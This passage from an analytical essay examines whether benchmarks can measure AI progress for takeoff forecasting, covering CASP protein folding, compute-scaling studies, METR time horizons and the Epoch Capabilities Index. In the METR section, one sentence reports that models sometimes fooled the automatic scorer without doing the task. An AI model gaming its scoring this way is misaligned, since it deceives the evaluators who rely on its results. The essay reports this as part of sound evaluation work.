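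Later contests moved on to harder problems. In 2022 the big improvement was in predicting complexes, which consist of several molecules bound together. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that 110 research groups from 22 countries took part in 2024. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls finding a single protein's overall fold "nearly solved", because the entrants missed no folds. Complexes were much harder, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. The top groups beat the standard AlphaFold programs partly by generating a huge number of candidate structures, but they had no strong advantage in recognising the best one.

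CASP (2026) says the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau". Its organisers designed the 2026 contest around problems where current methods do badly, such as antibodies attached to their targets, drug molecules attached to proteins, RNA, and proteins that switch between several shapes. The results came out in Rome at the end of November. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes, as Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their predictions.

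A modeller who wants one long curve of protein-folding ability has to stop it at about 2020, because the old score has had little room to rise since then and the contest has turned to different tasks.

### What computing power bought

Thompson, Ge and Manso studied how much of the progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding came from faster computers. They collected records of performance and computing power in each field, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope shows how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

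| Field | Data points | Change per tenfold increase in computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 GDT points | 87% |

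In all of these fields, performance rose by roughly equal steps while computing power multiplied. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the fields need exponential growth in computing power to make linear progress, and they expect progress to slow as chip prices fall more slowly.

The protein result is the weakest of the five. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the contests but could get computing-power figures for only five models. Two of these were AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, and the researchers had to estimate AlphaFold's figure from that of another program. With so little data, the standard error they report is compatible with a gain of anywhere from about 2 to 11 GDT points per tenfold increase in computing power.

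The oil result has a different problem. Drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, so Thompson and colleagues first removed that trend from the data. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold in two decades. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth would have added nearly 230 points to its success rate. A real success rate can't rise by more than 100 points, so the 43-point estimate depends heavily on how they estimated the trend they removed.

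A more general difficulty is that programs improved while computers were getting faster, so the effect of computing power estimated from historical records includes the effects of anything else that rose along with it. In chess, the fit leaves only 12 per cent of the variation unexplained. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at world-champion level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power.

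They defend their reading by noting that engineers test the effect of computing power directly. Weather forecasters, for example, can give the same calculation twice as much time and see whether the forecast improves. The Deep Blue team expected about 200 rating points from a machine ten times as fast, which is close to the 242 in the table. The slope for chess is therefore probably about right, even if the 88 per cent figure exaggerates how much of the historical improvement is explained by hardware.

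### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

Thorstad uses this kind of evidence to argue against an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI helped keep computing power growing exponentially. If intelligence responds to computing power as performance does in these five fields, it would still grow only linearly, which is far from an explosion. For intelligence to grow exponentially, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially.

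Equal steps in a score can still be large steps in practice. In chess, for example, the difference between two players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, predicts how they will score against each other, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. The next table applies Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242 points to a program playing against a copy of itself that has less computing power.

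| Computing power | Rating gain | Share of points won | Points won per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 242 | 80% | 4 |
| 100 times | 484 | 94% | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 98.5% | 65 |
| 10,000 times | 968 | 99.6% | 263 |

The rating rises in a straight line, which is the pattern Thorstad relies on. But points won per point lost quadruple at every step, so they grow exponentially as computing power does. The share of points won has almost stopped rising by the third row. All three columns describe the same games, and a rating has no true zero that would make it the natural choice.

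Folding scores can be converted into errors in a similar way. If all the residues are about equally far out of place, a gain of 6.7 GDT points corresponds to a fall in the error of about 17 per cent. Each further gain of that size then reduces the remaining error by the same percentage, although halving the error would take about 5,000 times as much computing power.

This reply weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad would have to show that the ability to do AI research behaves like the rating column. Someone who expects an explosion would have to show that it behaves more like the last column, and even there a tenfold increase in computing power brings only a fourfold gain. We can't tell from chess or proteins which column AI research ability more closely resembles. The evidence does count against the simplest kind of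 forecast, in which a machine with a thousand times the computing power is a thousand times as intelligent.

Ratings also become harder to interpret far above the human level. In 2021 the best chess program was rated 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest rating any person had reached. In a debate that year, Yudkowsky wondered whether ratings calculated from games among a few such programs still measure quite the same thing. His opponent, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, agreed that ratings are extremely problematic in that range.

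### Was AlphaFold a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaFold. Christiano expects takeoff to be fairly gradual because he thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that has already changed the world almost as much. He therefore predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year.

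Yudkowsky replied that a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology but have hardly any of its effect. AlphaFold led to AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein shapes. It combined many ideas that already had precedents in the field, yet it shocked specialists who had seen DeepMind's 2018 work. Yudkowsky thought this refuted people like Hanson, who he said would have expected someone else to build a system 90 per cent as good first.

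Christiano judged the size of a jump by its value. He would be surprised if a research project produced something worth far more than it cost, and he guessed that AlphaFold 2 was not such a case, though he admitted he had no idea what it was good for. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaFold 2 had not changed the world much, but he argued that this was because people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to use it.

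Christiano also attributed sudden jumps, such as the one made by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had led progress. He expects so much investment in AI before takeoff that no company will find a similar opportunity.

The contest scores support Yudkowsky's point that smooth past progress doesn't rule out a jump. Protein folding had 26 years of objective, public scores, and the 2020 result still came as a surprise. However, the scores also fit Christiano's explanation, since academic groups led the field until DeepMind arrived. AI research today looks more like the crowded industry he describes, with several companies spending billions of dollars on similar systems, so AlphaFold is weaker evidence about a takeoff than about neglected scientific problems.

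The debate also shows a limit of GDT. Both men could agree on how far the score rose and still disagree about how much had changed, because we can't tell from a score of 87 what anyone can do with the prediction.

### Folding without general ability

AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes but can't write a program or plan an experiment. It is as specialised as Deep Blue, so a protein-folding score of 87 is no evidence that a system can do anything else.

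General-purpose models have recently begun to predict protein shapes too, though this may not make the score more informative. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 AI agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on proteins from the 2024 contest. The agents could write and run programs but could not use specialised neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 GDT points with access to databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a good template, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with no template.

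Much of the skill therefore seems to lie in finding a similar protein and adapting its shape. *Calpha* (2026) reports that simply retrieving the nearest known structure scores 0.844 on one set of 200 recently published structures, using a related measure that runs from 0 to 1, so a good search program could score highly on such a set.

A model may also have learned a lot about proteins in training. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next residue. The latest Claude models could predict it, and Fable 5.2 did better than every open specialist model that Tu ran. The GPT-6.2 models showed no sign of the ability. Tu attributes the difference to the Claude models' training on large numbers of protein sequences. Predicting the next residue differs from predicting a protein's shape, but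 the comparison shows how much a model's biological skill can depend on what its developers put into the training data. It would be odd to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra, which did so well on ARC-AGI-3, is less intelligent because it can't complete a bacterial protein.

Ouyang (2026) makes a similar argument in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* about reports that general models now beat the best automated methods of the early CASP contests. Those methods date from the 1990s, when biologists knew far fewer protein structures, so a modern model can win by remembering more of them.

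A high score would be more interesting if the agent had no databases and the proteins were unlike any known before. Unless the agent had memorised the patterns, it would have had to devise a working method in a limited time, which is much closer to research. The score would then be evidence about the agent's ability to invent methods, and protein folding would be one convenient way to test that ability.

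Even so, the result would be hard to use in a takeoff model. The GDT scale ends at 100, and above about 90 it is hard to tell prediction errors from measurement errors. AI far beyond today's could score only a few points more than AlphaFold 2 did in 2020. CASP has added harder problems since then and can keep doing so, but a modeller would need a way to put the new and old scores on a common scale.

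Folding also fails Chalmers's condition that a capacity should help to increase itself. A more accurate protein structure may help a biologist develop a drug, but it doesn't help anyone design a better AI model.

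## Can programming tasks stand in for intelligence?

An AI that gets better at programming can help build better AI, unlike one that gets better at protein folding. AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and fixing whatever breaks. A modeller who could forecast AI's programming ability could therefore also forecast its ability to do a large part of AI research.

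Programming ability is also unusually easy to measure. A computer can run a program and check that it works, so nobody has to judge the result. Since many people program for a living, researchers can pay professionals to do a task and use the time they take to measure how hard the task is. The evaluation organisation METR used these two advantages to create the time horizon, now the best-known measure of progress in AI programming.

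The time horizon is good evidence about work with a clear goal that a computer can check. It is weaker evidence about the rest of research, and weaker still about intelligence in general. Even the ranking of models can change when only software engineering is measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks, but on software engineering alone Fable leads by 167 to 164.

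### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method, which is to collect tasks, time people on them, run AI models on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results.

The current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from about a second to 30 hours. Each has written instructions, such as to write a function or train a classifier, and an automatic scorer. METR doesn't count a set of small, separate jobs, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, as one long task, because different people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

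The people are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

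These professionals know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

METR then has each AI model attempt every task about six to eight times. Staff look for runs in which the model fooled the scorer without doing the work, and correct those scores. The time the model takes doesn't affect its horizon. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may never have spent two hours on a task.

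The last step is the curve. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1. METR assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles, and finds the line that best matches a model's successes and failures. Suppose the best line for some model is

log-odds of success = 6 − 0.75 × log₂(minutes)

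A 50% chance has log-odds of zero. The right-hand side is zero when log₂(minutes) is 8, so the 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes. For an 80% chance, the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂(minutes) is about 6.15 and the horizon is about 71 minutes.

| Task length for a person | Log-odds | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 99.8% |
| 16 minutes | 3 | 95% |
| 71 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
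| 256 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | −1.5 | 18% |

The distance between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the line's slope. A model with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1.5 instead of 0.75 would have an 80% horizon of about 135 minutes.

A model's 50 per cent chance of success lies somewhere between always completing half of the tasks and completing each task half of the time. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. In 83 per cent of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all ended the same way, compared with the 60 per cent they would expect if METR's curve gave the right chances and each run were independent. A model that has failed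 a task will therefore often fail it again.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks and found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date.

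In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original collection of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The same models had different horizons on the new collection. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

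The table gives METR's estimates from the 228 tasks. METR gets the intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
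| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The last two intervals overlap almost completely, so the figures don't show which of the two models is better. METR had nearly run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. When it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

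In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results from a new collection of harder tasks, including much longer ones and some open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also model a separate index, which they call MCI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original seven-month doubling time.

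Even people close to the work have underestimated the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Forty hours is about a working week, although METR measured the horizon with different tasks.

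### How exact are the numbers?

The long horizons depend on few tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The rest are estimates, as are most of the human times in the November collection.

METR has checked such estimates against real times for tasks where it has both. About 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. So if METR estimates that a task takes 16 hours, there is roughly one chance in five that it takes less than 4 hours or more than 64. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, because some tasks rank among the longest partly through error. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

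The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, which is better than the model really did. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The standard curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50 per cent. A model that stopped failing very easy tasks could therefore end up with a shorter 50% horizon, even though its 80% horizon would improve. Several other reasonable curves that METR tried on recent models lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100 per cent.

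A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public, so they could have been in a model's training data. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems on which it did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR regards the scores as legitimate and takes the drop as a sign of how noisy the measure is.

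Some corrections make the horizons longer. METR ignores failed human attempts when it averages the times, so a task that most professionals fail can look short if one of them solves it quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two professionals would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

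At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in today's horizon moves a forecast date by only about four months. An error in the doubling time matters much more. Going from a model that can do a week's work to one that can do a year's takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months each and more than three years at seven months each.

But ErnestScribbler varied only the human times, and the largest uncertainty probably comes from the choice of tasks. METR considers that choice more important than any choice in the analysis, and changing the tasks in version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. ErnestScribbler also had no data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it did, those tasks are longer than their recorded times suggest, and the horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows.

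### Are longer tasks always harder for AI?

METR's line assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for the 228 tasks. They used item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from who passed which tasks. They still assumed that longer tasks are never easier on average, but otherwise fitted the shape of the relationship to the data.

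The plot of difficulty for AI against the time a task takes a person was close to a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

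A model just too weak for most tasks in a flat stretch might complete half of the two-minute tasks, which gives it a horizon of two minutes. Because the two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, a slightly better successor could reach a horizon of 30 minutes. That is almost four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the original trend's rate.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by fitting them without some groups of related tasks, then predicting the results on those groups. The curves predicted these results better than the straight line did on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. A takeoff modeller would therefore probably be wrong to read the early part of the chart as steady growth in ability.

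The objection is weaker for recent results. For the strongest models, the straight line and the bent curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. However, they see no reason why the line should stay straight for tasks longer than those in the data. There could be another flat stretch between, say, a week and a month, which models would cross quickly without becoming much more capable, or a steep one, where progress would seem to stall. The data can't show which, because they only cover tasks of up to 30 hours.

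They also found that their own estimates of each model's ability, when put on METR's scale, were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from the improved curves were. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its tasks rather than a length of time. If so, the chart could be a sound record of programming ability even where the number of minutes is misleading.

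### Tidy tasks and messy work

Programming at work is rarely as tidy as a METR task. The instructions may be vague, other people may have to agree, and code that passes every test may still be hard for colleagues to use. METR accepts this, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job, because the professional knows the project, because AI has different horizons on other kinds of work, and because most jobs lack clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found in its 2025 paper that AI did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic scorer.

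The size of the difference is an open question. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks their staff gave to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

This comparison is indirect because METR had not measured the same models at that point. The longer horizons are estimates based on the models' scores on Epoch AI's combined index. Critics questioned that conversion and pointed out that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible with the information supplied, even a perfect AI would only just meet the 80 per cent standard, however short the tasks were.

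Still, there is little doubt that models do worse on real work than on benchmarks. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two have the highest scores on its index.

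For a takeoff model, it matters most whether the gap between real horizons and METR's is constant. If real horizons were always a thirtieth of METR's, they would double just as fast, and a modeller could delay the forecast by about five doubling times. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle this, but if the gap keeps growing, METR's trend overstates the speed of progress as well as the level.

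Outside programming, human time can fail as a measure of difficulty. METR says that its follow-up research, by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng in 2025, found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But Nguyen and Fithian recount that, for the questions about videos in that research, the time a person needed had little to do with whether AI could answer, and that METR itself doubted that a time horizon made sense for such tasks. Matthias Mertens and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

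If human time doesn't predict success, the curve is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50 per cent means very little. Such work may still have a single scale of difficulty, but estimating it would require a better measure than human time. Nguyen and Fithian raise this possibility for robotics. A one-week horizon in programming therefore can't be converted into a horizon for medicine or management, and modellers need separate data to forecast those.

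### When nobody can check the answer

A computer can mark answers in programming and mathematics, which makes an AI's performance in these fields easy to measure and also easy to improve. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and adjusts its weights to make successful answers more likely. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to become apparent, as with choosing a new research direction. A collection of automatically scored tasks will therefore tend to contain the tasks on which AI is improving fastest.

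For this reason, METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. In one task, the models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

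Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". This suggests improvement, but two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. There were only a few judgement tasks, and Matt Putz of METR says such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results, but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

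The weakness matters because AI research needs both kinds of work. Suppose that writing code and running experiments take four-fifths of the time on a research project, and deciding what to try and what the results mean takes the rest. If AI did the first part instantly and people still did the second, the project would go five times as fast. Further gains in the time horizon, however large, would not speed it up any more.

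## Can many tests be combined into one scale?

Many tests can be combined into one scale if enough AI models take overlapping sets of them. The combined score can track progress for much longer than any single benchmark, but it covers only abilities that someone has built a test for, and it hides differences between models.

Most benchmarks saturate, as METR's earlier tasks did, and Epoch AI finds that this tends to take one to three years. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 92 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1 per cent on a mock version of AIME, a competition for strong mathematics students. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 91 per cent on the mock AIME and 27 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87 per cent on FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.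 None of these tests can measure progress over the whole period, but researchers can link their scores using models that took more than one test.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Schools have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, was designed for this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, using the formula

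expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. If the benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73 per cent and one with a capability of 160 should score 88 per cent.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent. On the first ARC-AGI benchmark, with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. So ARC-AGI separates similar models better, but it saturates sooner.

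A small example shows how the method connects models that have no test in common.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not taken | 73% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1. On the old test, A's capability equals the test's difficulty and B's is 20 points above it. On the new test, B's capability is 10 points below the difficulty and C's is 10 points above it. C is therefore 20 points more capable than B and 40 points more capable than A.

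Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer has to estimate them together with the capabilities and difficulties, by looking for values that predict the known scores well. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity as well as a central estimate.

The scores do not determine the scale's unit or zero point. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the unit and zero point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these values are arbitrary, GPT-5's 15 per cent higher score does not mean it is 15 per cent more capable. Ten points also may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

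### What the combined scores show

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single capability number for each model explained on average 81 per cent of the variation in scores.

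The capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time, even though the capability estimates did not use release dates or training compute. The rise was 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Capability also closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and the paper gives a formula for converting one into the other. If we start from GPT-5 and add 0.55 units a year, the formula gives a horizon of roughly 30 hours for autumn 2026. That is close to METR's November result of about a working week, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

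The paper's estimate that software efficiency grows sixfold a year comes from the same scores. The paper isolates the effect of computing power by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same training recipe for every size in a generation. On average, ten times as much computing power raised capability by about 0.39 units. With computing power held fixed, better software raised the capability of frontier models by about 0.30 units a year. That is about three-quarters of the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, and matches the gain from a roughly sixfold increase.

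This estimate depends heavily on the choice of Llama generation. The first two generations give factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

### Detecting an acceleration

A sudden rise in the index could be an early sign of takeoff. The Rosetta Stone paper tested how quickly one could be detected, using artificial scores in which the rate of capability growth suddenly doubled. With realistic amounts of noise, the test detected the acceleration within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of the cases that had none.

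Suppose they monitor 100 separate periods, growth doubles in ten of them, and the test catches all ten. It will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be correct. The researchers recommend using the test alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate.

On the real scores, the test dated a change of pace to April 2024, when growth rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the test's threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later found that growth sped up in the same month, from about 8 points a year to 15. The size and date of the speed-up are uncertain, because only 17 models set a new record between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. The 90 per cent intervals run from a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 for the size and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI compared a line with a break in it to a single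 straight line, but not to a curve that steepens smoothly, so growth may have sped up gradually.

The break roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The table gives some of the scores Epoch used.

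| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 to 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153 to 157 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159 to 165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

The last two models are too close to rank. Their intervals are about 6 points wide, which is about five months of progress at the recent rate.

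GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in mid-September, almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, which was fitted to releases up to June. On this measure, the best models have improved quickly but steadily since late 2024, with no sign of a second acceleration by September.

### Is one number enough?

The formula predicts that a model with a higher ECI will do better on every benchmark than a model with a lower one. Real models break this rule. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a higher ECI than Claude Fable 5.1 but does worse than it at software engineering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also gives Astra a score of 170 for mathematics, which means it does as well there as we would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

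A single number still works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

Those figures partly reflect the passage of time. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with skill at arithmetic, because both increase with age. Similarly, almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if the abilities they test have nothing else in common. A better test would use only models from the same few months, but not many benchmarks have enough scores for that.

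Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. The second was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, so the paper calls this dimension "Claudiness".

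Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first dimension. Models may have one deep ability that helps with everything, so improving it raises all the scores. Or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve together because customers want all of them. Both explanations would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

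The pattern didn't last. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath in early 2026, while Fable 5 scored 88 per cent in June. Anthropic may have started to train its models harder on mathematics, or a general improvement may have eventually reached mathematics too.

If the abilities are separate, developers have to find training data for each one, and a rising index doesn't guarantee progress in the skills that limit research.

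### People on the same scale

Marking human level on the index would be useful because a takeoff starts at roughly that level, but no single position can put people above a model on one test and below it on another. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI benchmark, which were hard for many models. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, skilled people without specialist training scored 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored 95 per cent.

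One extension of the index deals with this by giving every model and every group of people four scores. The table shows how the best models compared with people at the end of August 2026.

| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
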